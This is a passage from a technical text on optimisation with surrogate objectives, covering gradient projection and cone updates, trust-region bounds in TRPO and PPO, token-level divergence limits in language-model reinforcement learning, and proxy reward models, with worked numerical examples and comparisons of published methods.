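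Dropping the surrogate when the gradients conflict is best if S matters only as a means to a higher J and conflicts are rare. If conflicts are common, training becomes ordinary gradient ascent on J and loses the long-term guidance the surrogate was meant to provide.

### Removing the part that opposes the true gradient

A designer who wants to keep more of the surrogate can subtract only the component of ∇S that points against ∇J:

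p = ∇S − (⟨∇J, ∇S⟩ / ‖∇J‖²) ∇J

In the example, p = (6, −8) + 0.56 × (3, 4) = (7.68, −5.76), which is at right angles to ∇J. S still rises at a rate of 9.6 per unit distance along p, only 4% less than along ∇S.

The trouble is that λ is now exactly zero, so the smoothness bound allows no step at all under C = 0.

Still, the projection helps a lot if the designer permits a small loss. With L = 2, a step of 0.1 along ∇S loses between 0.13 and 0.15, whereas the same step along p loses at most 0.01. Shorter steps also reduce the maximum total loss over a given distance. Ten steps of 0.1 could lose up to 0.1 in total, but a hundred steps of 0.01 could lose at most 0.01 if the system recomputes p before each step.

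Projection also requires a good estimate of the direction of ∇J. Hsieh, Thornton and colleagues (2024), in *Careful with that Scalpel*, consider the case where the noise in a batch is much larger than the gradient itself, so the estimate points in an almost random direction. For a model with n parameters, projecting against this estimate removes on average only 1/n of the surrogate's gradient, so with a million parameters nearly all of the conflict remains.

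To fix this, they project against a running average of the main gradient over recent batches. In their experiments on images and text, this gave better trade-offs between the two objectives, while many methods without the average did about as well as adding the two losses. The average includes gradients from earlier parameter values, so it has to adapt faster than the parameters change.

### Adding enough of the true gradient

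To make λ positive, the designer can add a multiple μ of the true gradient:

x = ∇S + μ∇J

The inner product of x with ∇J is ⟨∇J, ∇S⟩ + μ‖∇J‖². It is positive when

μ > −⟨∇J, ∇S⟩ / ‖∇J‖²

which is 14/25 = 0.56 in the example. At exactly 0.56, x is the projected gradient p. There is also an upper limit if S is to keep rising, since the inner product of x with ∇S is 100 − 14μ. Any μ between 0.56 and about 7.14 therefore raises both objectives, at least for a short step.

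For a step of a given length s, a barely positive λ is not enough. The bound λs − Ls²/2 ≥ C requires λ to be at least

λ* = Ls/2 + C/s

Since p is at right angles to ∇J, we can write x as p + β∇J, where β is the amount by which μ exceeds its minimum. The length of x is then √(‖p‖² + β²‖∇J‖²), and λ is β‖∇J‖² divided by that length. Setting λ equal to λ* and solving gives

β = λ*‖p‖ / (‖∇J‖ √(‖∇J‖² − λ*²))

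This applies when λ* lies between zero and ‖∇J‖. If λ* is larger than ‖∇J‖, the bound cannot guarantee that any direction meets the requirement, so the step has to be shorter.

With L = 2, C = 0 and s = 1, λ* is 1 and β is about 0.39, so μ is about 0.95. The update direction is then roughly (8.86, −4.19), and S initially rises at a rate of 8.8. The designer gives up 12% of the surrogate's slope to guarantee that a step of length 1 will not lower J.

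Gong, Liu and Liu (2021), in *Bi-objective Trade-off with Dynamic Barrier Gradient Descent*, arrive at the same family of updates from a different direction. They look for the vector closest to ∇S whose inner product with ∇J is at least some bound b. The solution is

μ = max(0, (b − ⟨∇J, ∇S⟩) / ‖∇J‖²)

One choice is b = ‖∇J‖², which gives μ = 1.56 in the example. Another makes b proportional to a floor on J minus J's current value. When J is above the floor, b is negative and J may fall at a limited rate, but when J is below the floor, it has to rise. By default, their algorithm uses the smaller of these two values. They prove that in continuous time, once J is above the floor, it never falls below it. This is similar to the requirement C = J(start) − J(now), although a finite step also needs an allowance for curvature.

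Near a peak of J, μ can grow without limit. *On the Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Nonconvex Simple Bilevel Optimization* (2025) notes that this happens as the main gradient vanishes, if the other gradient still opposes it. An estimate of ∇J can also be close to zero by chance, far from any peak. *Stochastic Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization* (2026) therefore adds a small constant ρ to the denominator and proves that the method still converges with suitable batch sizes.

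This fix protects individual updates less well. With b = ‖∇J‖² and exact gradients, λ stays positive only if ρ is below ‖∇J‖⁴/|⟨∇J, ∇S⟩|. That limit is about 45 in the example, but only 0.045 if ∇J is ten times shorter. A constant ρ that seems safe early in training can therefore be too large near the peak of J, where following the surrogate can then lower J.

Developers already use this kind of update to stop fine-tuning from damaging a language model's safety training. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) removes the part of the user's task gradient that opposes the gradient of a safety objective, then adds a multiple of the safety gradient. If J is the safety objective, this update is p + β∇J. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports conflicts in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps and projects only one of the two gradients, chosen at random. This is riskier for J, because adding a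 projected ∇J to an unaltered ∇S can still give a negative λ when ∇S is much longer than ∇J.

Whether it is worth keeping S rising depends on why the designer uses S. Hsieh and colleagues distinguish auxiliary objectives that only guide training, such as a penalty on large weights, from those that measure something valuable in itself, such as performance on a second dataset. The case for adding just enough of ∇J is strongest for the second kind, and for surrogates such as exploration objectives that need to keep influencing the update when the gradients conflict.

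### Combining both rectified gradients

The designer can also rectify the true gradient, by removing the part of it that opposes the surrogate:

q = ∇J − (⟨∇J, ∇S⟩ / ‖∇S‖²) ∇S

In the example, q = (3.84, 2.88). Moving along q leaves S unchanged to first order, just as moving along p leaves J unchanged. For an update αq + βp with positive weights, the two inner products therefore separate:

⟨∇J, x⟩ = α‖q‖² and ⟨∇S, x⟩ = β‖p‖²

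Raising α improves only J, and raising β improves only S. Updates of this form cover every direction in the plane of the two gradients that makes an acute angle with both. These directions form a cone 180° − φ wide, or about 74° here. Adding ∇J to ∇S with μ between 0.56 and 7.14 also gives a direction in this cone.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed adding the rectified gradients for networks that learn several tasks at once. They point out that adding the raw gradients still improves the sum of the objectives when the gradients only conflict. Harm occurs when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the curvature is high, because a step then gains less on the dominant task, and loses more on the other, than a linear estimate would give. Their method improved performance on multi-task reinforcement learning by more than 30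 percentage points. For two convex losses, they prove that it reaches either the optimum of the sum or a point where the gradients are exactly opposed, so that p and q are both zero and the updates stop.

### A cone with a guaranteed step

Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, choose the weights so that a single step size works for both objectives. These are a controller's expected return, which corresponds to J, and a measure of its risk of breaking safety constraints, which corresponds to −S, though the controller's designers care about both.

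They first show why a fixed mixture of the raw gradients is unreliable. If the update is w∇J + (1 − w)∇S and c = −⟨∇J, ∇S⟩ is positive, both objectives rise only when

c / (‖∇J‖² + c) < w < ‖∇S‖² / (‖∇S‖² + c)

In the example, w must be between 0.36 and 0.88, so equal weights work. If ∇S becomes ten times longer, the range becomes 0.85 to 0.99, and equal weights lower J. The range also narrows as the angle between the gradients grows. With lengths of 5 and 10 and a cosine of −0.9, it is only 0.64 to 0.69, and it closes at 2/3 when the gradients point in opposite directions. Any weight chosen at the start of training can therefore stop working later. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about weighted losses for language models that learn from conflicting human preferences.

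Hao and colleagues instead give each rectified gradient a weight that depends on the length of the *other* gradient:

α = ‖∇S‖ / (‖∇J‖ + ‖∇S‖), β = ‖∇J‖ / (‖∇J‖ + ‖∇S‖)

The two parts of the update then have equal length. In the example, α = 2/3 and β = 1/3, and the update is (2.56, 1.92) + (2.56, −1.92) = (5.12, 0). This has the same direction as the sum of the two unit vectors at the start, and algebra shows that the two directions always match. The projections therefore affect the length of the update but aren't needed to find its direction. Multiplying S by a constant leaves the direction unchanged.

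The table compares the choices for the same pair of gradients. The last column uses L = 2.

| Update | Direction | Slope of J (λ) | Slope of S | Best guaranteed gain in J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow ∇S | (6, −8) | −1.4 | 10 | none |
| Follow ∇J | (3, 4) | 5 | −2.8 | 6.25 |
| Remove the opposing part of ∇S | (7.68, −5.76) | 0 | 9.6 | none |
| Add 1.56 × ∇J to ∇S | (10.68, −1.76) | 2.31 | 7.22 | 1.33 |
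| Combine both, weights of Hao and colleagues | (5.12, 0) | 3 | 6 | 2.25 |

The step limit follows from the smoothness bound. For any update x, J is certain to rise if η is below 2⟨∇J, x⟩/(L‖x‖²). Each part of the cone update has length ‖∇J‖‖∇S‖ sin φ/(‖∇J‖ + ‖∇S‖), so x is at most twice that long. Substituting this length and the value of ⟨∇J, x⟩, the factors of sin φ cancel, and the limit on η is at least

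(‖∇J‖ + ‖∇S‖) / (2L‖∇S‖)

This always exceeds 1/(2L). The same argument works for S with its own smoothness constant. So if L is now the larger of the two constants, any η below 1/(2L) raises the return and reduces the risk, whatever the angle between the gradients or their relative lengths. In the example, if both constants are 2, a step with η just under 0.25 moves the parameters 1.28 units and increases J by at least about 2.2 and S by at least about 6.0.

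Theorem 4.3 needed a smoothness constant only for J. The extra assumption is the price of a guarantee for S as well.

The gain still depends on the angle φ and, for a given η, is proportional to sin²φ. At 179 degrees, sin²φ is about 0.0003, so the gain is close to zero. When sin φ falls below a threshold, the algorithm stops using the cone and follows the risk gradient alone. This is sensible if safety comes first, but it lowers the return almost as fast as possible. A designer who uses the method to protect J from a surrogate should have it fall back to ∇J instead.

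Hao and colleagues also prove that if the risk gradient is never small while the risk is well above its minimum, the policy gets close to the minimum risk in a finite number of updates and stays there. It then reaches a point where no direction increases the return much without also increasing the risk.

All these proofs assume exact gradients. The algorithm estimates them from episodes and a learned risk function, omits some weighting factors, and may clip its updates as PPO does. The guaranteed slopes are smallest when the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, so even a small error there could make the true λ negative. A designer can guard against this by computing the cone update from one batch and testing its λ on a new batch.

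### What an earlier method guarantees

*Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) combines the same two rectified gradients with fixed weights of one half. It uses this combination when the safety cost is near its limit, and follows only the reward gradient or only the safety gradient when the cost is far from it. Its proof allows η up to 1/L, but shows only that the *sum* of the two objectives rises.

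The sum of S and J can rise while J falls. Suppose S is linear and J has curvature −L = −2 in every direction, so that the sum also has a smoothness constant of 2. With η = 0.5, the method moves the parameters in the example by (2.88, −0.72). S rises by 23.0 and J falls by 3.1, so the sum increases, consistent with the theorem, but J does not improve monotonically.

A smaller η would fix this case, but how small it must be depends on the relative lengths of the gradients. If ∇S were ten times longer, η would have to be below 0.005 to keep J from decreasing with equal weights. With the weights of Hao and colleagues, any η below 0.25 would still work.

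Gu and colleagues also argue that their update is better because it is longer than the average of the raw gradients. This is a weak argument, since raising η lengthens any update. Their experiments are better evidence. On a task where a simulated humanoid has to stand up, rectifying both gradients gave better reward and safety than rectifying only one.

### The control experiments

Hao and colleagues first tested their method on emergency braking, where a car has to stop before an obstacle without braking harder than necessary. They compared it with four established methods from 15 starting states. After 1,600 updates, their method stopped the car safely from all 15, at a cost averaging 1.05% above the optimum. Constrained Policy Optimization also stopped the car safely every time, but its average cost was 39.44% above the optimum. The other three methods each failed from at least one starting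 state.

They then ran four simulated robot tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, five times each. The table shows the percentage of episodes that broke a constraint and the average return, both over the last tenth of training.

| Task | Hao and colleagues: violations, return | Gu and colleagues: violations, return |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 4.9%, 23.7 | 42.8%, 22.0 |
| CarGoal | 0.5%, 28.6 | 11.9%, 24.9 |
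| DoggoGoal | 0.3%, 25.1 | 16.8%, 8.8 |
| RacecarGoal | 4.5%, 13.9 | 6.6%, 15.2 |

The newer method broke fewer constraints on every task and achieved a higher return on three of them. However, it also uses a new measure of risk, which covers a longer horizon and includes how badly a constraint is broken, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement comes from the cone. On PointGoal, nearly one episode in twenty still broke a constraint. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that the expected risk falls.

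### Conflicts that come back

Changing one update does not prevent a conflict at the next. *Recon* (2023) measured the angles between task gradients throughout training and found that methods of this kind made conflicts only slightly less frequent, and sometimes more frequent. It instead finds the layers where tasks conflict most and gives each task a separate copy of those layers. This suits a network that performs several tasks, but it helps little when J and S evaluate the same actions of the same policy.

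Conflicts are also harder to resolve when there are several surrogates. *Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning* (2025) points out that projecting gradients against each other in pairs can leave some conflicts unresolved, so it projects each gradient against all the others together. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that the method of Yu and colleagues depends on processing the tasks in random order, which suggests that removing the conflicting part may not always be right. A designer who needs to protect only J can avoid most of these problems by adding the surrogates together and treating the total as a single S. Some surrogates may then fall, but the guarantee for J depends only on the λ of the final update.

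## Surrogates computed from an earlier policy's data

Most policy optimisation follows the reweighted surrogate described earlier, whose gradient equals ∇J at the policy that collected the data. At that policy, the cosine between the two gradients is 1 and λ takes its largest possible value, ‖∇J‖. Further updates from the same batch are riskier because the two gradients can diverge.

### The performance difference identity

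An exact formula relates the returns of any two policies. Let V(s) be the return that the old policy expects from state s onwards. The old policy's advantage for an action, A(s, a), is the average of

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward for the step and s′ is the next state. Now suppose that the new policy runs an episode, and add up these terms with the usual discounts. The γV(s′) from each step cancels the −V(s) from the next one, which leaves the total discounted reward minus the value of the starting state. The first averages J(new), and the second averages J(old) because both policies start from the same states. Therefore

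J(new) − J(old) = E_new[ Σₜ γᵗ A(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where E_new is an average over the new policy's episodes. This is the performance difference identity, which Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, credit to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*.

The identity requires episodes from the new policy, which the system does not have yet. The surrogate uses the old policy's episodes instead and corrects only for the choice of action:

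S(new) − J(old) = E_old[ Σₜ γᵗ ρₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here ρₜ is the new policy's probability for the action divided by the old policy's. The surrogate leaves out the change in how often the system visits each state. This doesn't affect the gradient at the old policy, because that policy's average advantage is zero in every state. After a small policy update, the error comes from multiplying the change in state visits by the new policy's average advantage over the old one. Both are small, so the error grows with the square of the policy change.

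Suppose that a robot makes two turns and earns 1 if exactly one of them is to the right. It turns right with the same probability p each time, so J = 2p(1 − p). If the old policy has p = 0.3, its return is 0.42, and both S and J have a slope of 0.8 there. The surrogate is a straight line in p, while J curves downwards:

| New p | Gain in S | Gain in J |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
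| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.56 | −0.42 |

The gradients agree exactly at the start but conflict once p exceeds 0.5. Maximising S fully gives p = 1, so the robot always turns right twice and never earns any reward.

### Bounding the error

Kakade and Langford kept the new policy close to the old one by mixing the old policy with a candidate, which the new policy follows with probability α at each step. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and R, and the candidate has a positive average advantage g in the states that the old policy visits, then α = (1−γ)g/(4R) guarantees a gain of at least g²/(8R). This gain grows with the square of the slope, as λ²/(2L) does. But the updates are tiny. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and g = 0.1, the new policy follows the candidate in one choice out of 4,000.

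Schulman and colleagues considered mixtures too unwieldy for practical use and extended the result to any two policies. They measured the distance between the policies by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities, or the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others. D is the largest total variation in any state, and A_max is the largest absolute advantage.

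The new policy's average advantage in a state is at most 2D·A_max. After t choices, the chance that the two policies have taken different paths is at most tD. The error at that step is at most twice the product of these two limits, and adding up the discounted errors gives

J(new) − J(old) ≥ [S(new) − J(old)] − 4γ A_max D² / (1−γ)²

An update is therefore safe if the surrogate's gain minus this penalty is at least C. The bound has the same form as λs − Ls²/2, but D measures how much the behaviour changes instead of how far the parameters move. The bound therefore applies to deep networks, which may have no finite L.

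For an episode of n steps without discounting, the penalty is 2n(n−1)A_max D². In the robot example, n is 2, the largest advantage is 0.7 and D is the change in p. The bound guarantees that J will not fall below its starting value for any p from 0.3 to about 0.58. J actually stays above that value until p = 0.7, so the guarantee is quite good for such a short episode.

It is much worse for long episodes. The gain in S cannot exceed 2D·A_max/(1−γ), so it can match the penalty only if D is at most (1−γ)/(2γ). With γ = 0.99, this is about 0.5%. The rule therefore rejects any update that moves more than half a per cent of the probability in even one state, however good the update is. (A later version of the bound halves the penalty, which raises the limit to 1%.)

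### How TRPO and PPO relax the rule

Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty in their theorem would make the steps very small. Their practical algorithm, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), drops the penalty and maximises S within a trust region, a set of policies close to the old one as measured by KL divergence. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the old policy's probability to the new one's. Pinsker's inequality relates it to the total variation, whose square is at most half the KL divergence.

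TRPO limits the average divergence over the states in the batch, because it cannot check every possible state. In the experiments by Schulman and colleagues, this worked about as well as limiting the largest divergence, and the return usually rose steadily. But the average can stay small even when the policy changes drastically in a rare state. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a policy that changes a lot in only one state, which the old policy reaches with probability p. As p shrinks, the average divergence approaches zero but the largest divergence stays the same.

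*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proves that limiting the average divergence between the old and new policies still bounds how far the return can fall, though it does not guarantee monotonic improvement. Using the average in place of the maximum remains common. For example, *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) states the worst-case bound for language models, then uses the average to keep the problem tractable.

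Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) replaces the trust region with a simpler method, clipping. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) states that maximising S without a constraint leads to excessively large updates, and proposes clipping the ratio ρ to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. For each sampled action, the objective uses the smaller of ρA and the clipped ratio times A. Raising a good action's ratio above 1.2 or lowering a bad action's ratio below 0.8 therefore doesn't increase the objective further.

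In the robot example, with exact advantages, PPO's objective peaks at p = 0.44. The return there is 0.493, close to the best possible 0.5, so clipping works well. But the ratio for right turns is 1.47, far outside the clipping range. Clipping stops an action's own term in the objective from pushing its probability further, but the terms for other actions can still change it. Here, the terms for bad left turns keep raising p, the probability of turning right, until the ratio for left turns falls to 0.8.

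*Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) therefore states that PPO's objective does not define a formal trust region. It adds that the theory of mirror learning gives PPO improvement guarantees, but these apply to an idealised update that maximises the objective exactly over all possible policies.

Vaswani, Bachem and colleagues (2022), in *A general class of surrogate functions for stable and efficient reinforcement learning*, give a condition that also works for neural networks. If S equals J at the current policy and is never above J, any update that raises S also raises J. They point out that the surrogates in TRPO and PPO do not meet this condition, and they construct one that does by subtracting a divergence penalty. To cover every network, however, their theorem requires a weight of about four million on that penalty for two actions, rewards between 0 and 1 and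 γ = 0.99, which again makes the steps extremely small.

### Measurements on simulated robots

The limits used in practice are much looser. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) reports TRPO runs with KL limits between 0.04 and 0.13, chosen by a search for good settings. By Pinsker's inequality, these allow a total variation of 0.14 to 0.25, roughly 30 to 50 times the half per cent above.

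Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the gradients and surrogates in PPO and TRPO behave as the theory assumes. They trained both algorithms on simulated robots, with 2,048 state-action pairs per iteration. For the humanoid robot, they approximated the true gradient using ten million pairs from the same policy and compared it with estimates from smaller samples. With about 2,000 pairs, the cosine similarity between the estimated and approximate true gradients was low. It fell further later in training and was sometimes zero or negative, yet the policies kept improving.

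A likely explanation is that an unbiased estimate still has a positive inner product with ∇J on average. Over hundreds of updates, the small gains accumulate while much of the noise cancels. This does not help a designer who needs every update to be safe.

Ilyas and colleagues also plotted the surrogate S and the true return J along the update direction. Early in training the two rose together, but later updates often raised S and lowered J. With several orders of magnitude more data, TRPO's surrogate matched J much more closely, but they still consistently found PPO steps that lowered J.

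Sampling noise therefore does not fully explain the PPO result. Their PPO made ten passes over each batch, which moves the policy further from the old one. It also clipped and normalised the rewards, whereas their TRPO did neither, so the two algorithms differed in more than their trust regions. Both estimated advantages with a learned value network, whose predictions on one walking task were off by about 50%. Errors like these may make ∇S differ from ∇J even before the first update.

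These results date from 2018 and used networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, so the exact cosines may not apply to modern systems. The later tests by Sullivan and colleagues were more favourable to PPO, which lost almost no return at the cliffs they identified.

### From whole responses to tokens

In a language model, each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far. As mentioned earlier, Zheng and colleagues replace the product of a response's token ratios with a sum. To see why, write each token's ratio as 1 + eₜ, where eₜ is small. Multiplying out gives

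ρ₁ρ₂…ρₙ = 1 + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) + products of two or more e's

Near the old policy, the products are negligible and the remaining sum has the same gradient as the token-level objective. The approximation worsens quickly with length. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.001, the sum gives 2 and the true product is 2.7. If each ratio is 1.01, the sum gives 11 and the true product is about 21,000.

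Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive the exact error. If R is the reward for a response, then

J(new) − J(old) = E_old[ R Σₜ (ρₜ − 1) ] − E_old[ R Σₜ (ρₜ − 1)(1 − ρₜ₊₁…ρₙ) ]

The first term is the gain in the surrogate. The second is the error, which multiplies the change at each token by the change in everything that follows. The surrogate corrects the probability of each token but treats the rest of the response as if the old policy had written it.

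Zheng and colleagues split each token's ratio into two factors. One is staleness, which grows as the system takes several updates from a batch. The other is a numerical mismatch, which arises because developers usually generate responses with a fast inference engine and compute gradients with a separate training engine. The two engines give slightly different probabilities for the same parameters, so the policies can differ even before the first update, and the cosine at the start is only approximately 1.

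The mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their sub-networks, or experts, for each token. A tiny numerical difference can change which experts are chosen, and this can change the probabilities a great deal. One remedy, Routing Replay, records the experts chosen earlier and reuses them when computing the gradient. Zheng and colleagues admit that this biases training, because the model with fixed experts is not quite the model they want to improve.

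These ideas were tested on a model with 30 billion parameters. With one update per batch, the basic policy gradient with ratio correction was the most stable method. With several updates per batch, training needed both clipping and Routing Replay to stay stable. These results fit the theory, since clipping limits staleness and Routing Replay can reduce both staleness and the numerical mismatch.

### How small the divergence must be

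For long responses, the classical error bound is almost useless. *Trust Region Masking* considers responses of n = 4,096 tokens with a reward between 0 and 1. Let K be the largest KL divergence at any token. By Pinsker's inequality, the penalty 2n(n−1)D² is at most n(n−1)K. With K = 0.0001, n(n−1)K is about 1,677, although the return cannot change by more than 1.

The paper derives tighter bounds by limiting how far the text so far can drift. The classical argument adds up the total variation of the tokens, so the drift grows in proportion to the number of tokens. KL divergences also add up, but total variation grows only with the square root of their sum. Using this square root reduces the bound from 1,677 to 35. If the divergence of the whole response is also known, a "mixed" bound uses it directly:

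error ≤ 2n √(K × K_response)

With K_response = 0.01, this gives 8.2. A version that measures total variation directly, instead of inferring it from KL, gives 4.1. The last column below shows how small K has to be for each bound to reach 1, assuming for the mixed bounds that the divergence of the whole response shrinks in proportion to K.

| Bound | Error at K = 0.0001 | K for an error of 1 |
|---|---|---|
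| Classical | 1,677 | 0.00000006 |
| Square-root drift | 35 | 0.000003 |
| Mixed, from KL | 8.2 | 0.000012 |
| Mixed, from total variation | 4.1 | 0.000024 |

An error bound of 1 is still far too large to guarantee an improvement. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected reward cannot change by more than the total variation between the old and new distributions of whole responses, which is 0.05 in the paper's example. A roughly accurate surrogate will therefore show a gain of at most about 0.05, much too small to outweigh an error of 4.1.

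We can work out when a guarantee becomes realistic. Let D be the largest total variation at any token and D_response the total variation for the whole response. The second mixed bound is then 4nD × D_response. The possible gain is at most D_response, so the bound is smaller than the possible gain only if

D < 1/(4n)

For 4,096 tokens this limit is about 0.00006, whereas the paper's example has D = 0.005, which is 82 times larger. The corresponding limit on the KL is K < 1/(8n²), or about 0.0000000075, which is about 13,000 times smaller than the value in the example. The other worst-case bounds lead to similar limits.

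Such a small limit does not necessarily prevent learning. If every token moves by 0.00006 in a helpful direction, the distribution of whole responses can shift by up to 25%. But the limit applies to every text the model might produce, and a single switch of experts can violate it.

### Masking whole responses

The paper's practical method computes the KL divergence at every token of a response and drops the whole response from the gradient if the largest value exceeds a threshold. The divergences are exact because the system stores the inference engine's output for the full vocabulary and computes the training engine's output anyway.

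The paper argues that PPO's clipping cannot do this. Suppose a token in a bad response has probability 0.001 under the inference engine and 0.9 under the training engine, so the ratio is 900. (The paper states the two probabilities the other way round, which would give a ratio of 1/900.) PPO clips a bad action only when its ratio is too low, so it does not clip this one, and numerical noise produces an enormous gradient. Dropping only that token would remove the gradient, but the two policies would be just as far apart.

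Dropping the whole response does not bring them closer either. The paper acknowledges that its error bound requires the KL limit to hold for every text the model can reach. It recommends keeping the acceptance rate above 70% as a check, but the mask rejects a response only when the limit has been broken, so even one rejection means the bound does not apply.

An alternative guarantee in the appendix does not need the condition, but it raises the required surrogate gain by the rejection rate. Rejecting 30% of responses would raise it by 0.3, which is more than one update is likely to achieve.

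The mask also favours short responses, since a long one has more chances to contain a token above the threshold. If one token in 10,000 exceeds the threshold at random, the mask rejects about 5% of responses with 500 tokens and 34% of those with 4,096. The paper suggests variants that average over the response to reduce this bias.

The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter model on maths problems. PPO's clipping made training less stable, whereas masking kept it stable, and scores on a competition test kept improving. The masking threshold was either 0.05 for the largest divergence or 0.001 for the average. With looser thresholds of 0.1 and 0.002, neither rule worked alone, but the two worked together. A threshold of 0.05 is 500 times the K at which the best bounds were still above 4. The experiments therefore support masking as a way to remove bad data, but they don't test the guarantee.

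### Replacing PPO's clip

Qi and colleagues keep the token-by-token approach but replace the probability ratio, which they argue is a poor guide to how far the policy has moved. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although only about 1% of the probability mass has moved. PPO allows a fall from 0.99 to 0.80, where the ratio is 0.81, although 19% of the mass has moved.

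Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) blocks a token's update if the update would push the token's ratio further from 1 and the estimated divergence is above a threshold. The simplest estimate is the change in the sampled token's own probability. This can understate the total variation, because probability may also move between the other tokens. However, tracking the 20 most likely tokens as well gave similar results.

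Qi and colleagues tested several methods on 1,460 maths problems that the initial model could already solve, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. Methods with no trust region collapsed despite very low learning rates, whereas DPPO achieved nearly perfect rewards. MiniRL, the baseline algorithm of Zheng and colleagues, also collapsed. It clips based on how far the policy has moved from the training engine's version of the old policy, although the inference engine generates the responses. DPPO collapsed too when Qi and colleagues changed it to measure from the training engine's version.

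This is good evidence that designers should measure distance from the policy that produced the data, as the error bound requires. It does not contradict the stable runs reported by Zheng and colleagues, who used a much larger model and added Routing Replay when they reused data.

A further test traced the collapse to at most 0.5% of updates, those on tokens in bad responses whose probability had already fallen by more than 0.5. Blocking these updates stabilised an otherwise unconstrained method, but blocking only those where the probability had fallen by more than 0.8 did not. A limit on the average divergence could easily miss such rare changes.

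Qi and colleagues also give a bound based on average divergence, which they describe as tighter for long responses. Its penalty is 4ξD_sum, where ξ is the largest possible reward and D_sum is the sum of a response's token-level total variations, averaged over responses. But the surrogate gain cannot exceed 2ξD_sum, because the average size of ρ − 1 at a token is twice the total variation there. The bound can therefore limit a loss but cannot guarantee an improvement.

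*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varies the limit by position. A change to an early token affects everything after it, so its contribution to the error bound is proportional to the number of tokens still to come. For most of the paper's models, its method, CPPO, limits total variation to 0.15 at the first token, rising gradually to about 0.19 at the last. CPPO also tightens the limit for the next token if the average divergence so far exceeds a running budget.

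They compared several methods on competition maths problems from 2024 to 2026. The table gives the best average score, in per cent, that each method reached within the same number of training steps. GRPO is a variant of PPO that measures a response's advantage against other responses to the same prompt.

| Method | What it limits | 1.7B | 1.7B base | 8B base | 30B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
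| GRPO | Ratio of each token | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| DPPO | Divergence of each token | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| Response mask, largest KL | Worst token in a response | 25.2 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
| Response mask, average KL | Average over a response | 26.9 | 11.7 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
| CPPO | Divergence by position, plus a running budget | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

The mask on the largest KL did much worse than GRPO on the 30-billion-parameter model. Responses in that run could be up to about 16,000 tokens long, twice the limit for the other models, so the bias against long responses may partly explain the result.

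The comparison between DPPO and CPPO is the most informative because both use the same divergence measure and basic threshold. On the 1.7B model, the position limits and the running budget each improved on DPPO when used alone. Assigning the same position limits to tokens in random order worked less well, which suggests that being stricter with early tokens helps.

The theoretical guarantee cannot explain these gains. With the settings for the 1.7B model, Mao and colleagues' improvement bound is up to eight times tighter than the bound for a uniform limit, but it still allows an error of more than 300,000 for responses of 8,000 tokens and a reward of at most 1.

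## Reward models and verifiers in place of the true reward

A reward model or a verifier (a program that checks answers, for instance by running tests on code) usually gives only proxy scores, and finding the true reward may require an expert to read each answer. That is too slow to do at every update, so the designer needs to know which errors in the proxy make λ negative.

### The sign of λ for a softmax policy

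Take a single prompt with a finite list of possible outputs. Each output y has its own adjustable score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities π(y). Raising the score of y makes y more likely and takes probability from the other outputs in proportion to how likely they already were. The slope of the true return with respect to that score is therefore

π(y) × (r(y) − J) = π(y) A_true(y)

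where r(y) is the true reward of y and A_true(y) is its advantage. By the same argument, the slope of the surrogate is π(y) A_proxy(y). Multiplying the two slopes for each output and adding up gives

⟨∇J, ∇S⟩ = Σ π(y)² A_true(y) A_proxy(y)

An output adds to this sum if its two rewards are both above their respective averages or both below them. Because the probability is squared, common outputs count much more than rare ones. If the advantages are equal, an output with probability 0.9 counts 324 times as much as one with probability 0.05.

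The natural gradient removes one factor of π(y) from the update, so each score moves in proportion to A_proxy(y). The inner product of this update with ∇J is

Σ π(y) A_true(y) A_proxy(y)

which is the ordinary covariance of the two rewards. The two sums always have the same sign when there are only two outputs, or when all outputs are equally likely. With three outputs they can disagree:

| Output | π | True reward | Proxy reward | A_true | A_proxy | Term in the weighted sum | Term in the covariance |
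|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.225 | 0.05 | −0.025 | −0.00101 | −0.0011 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.85 | −0.10 | 0.60 | −0.00015 | −0.0030 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.80 | −0.15 | +0.00030 | +0.0060 |
| Total | 1 | | | | | −0.0009 | +0.0019 |

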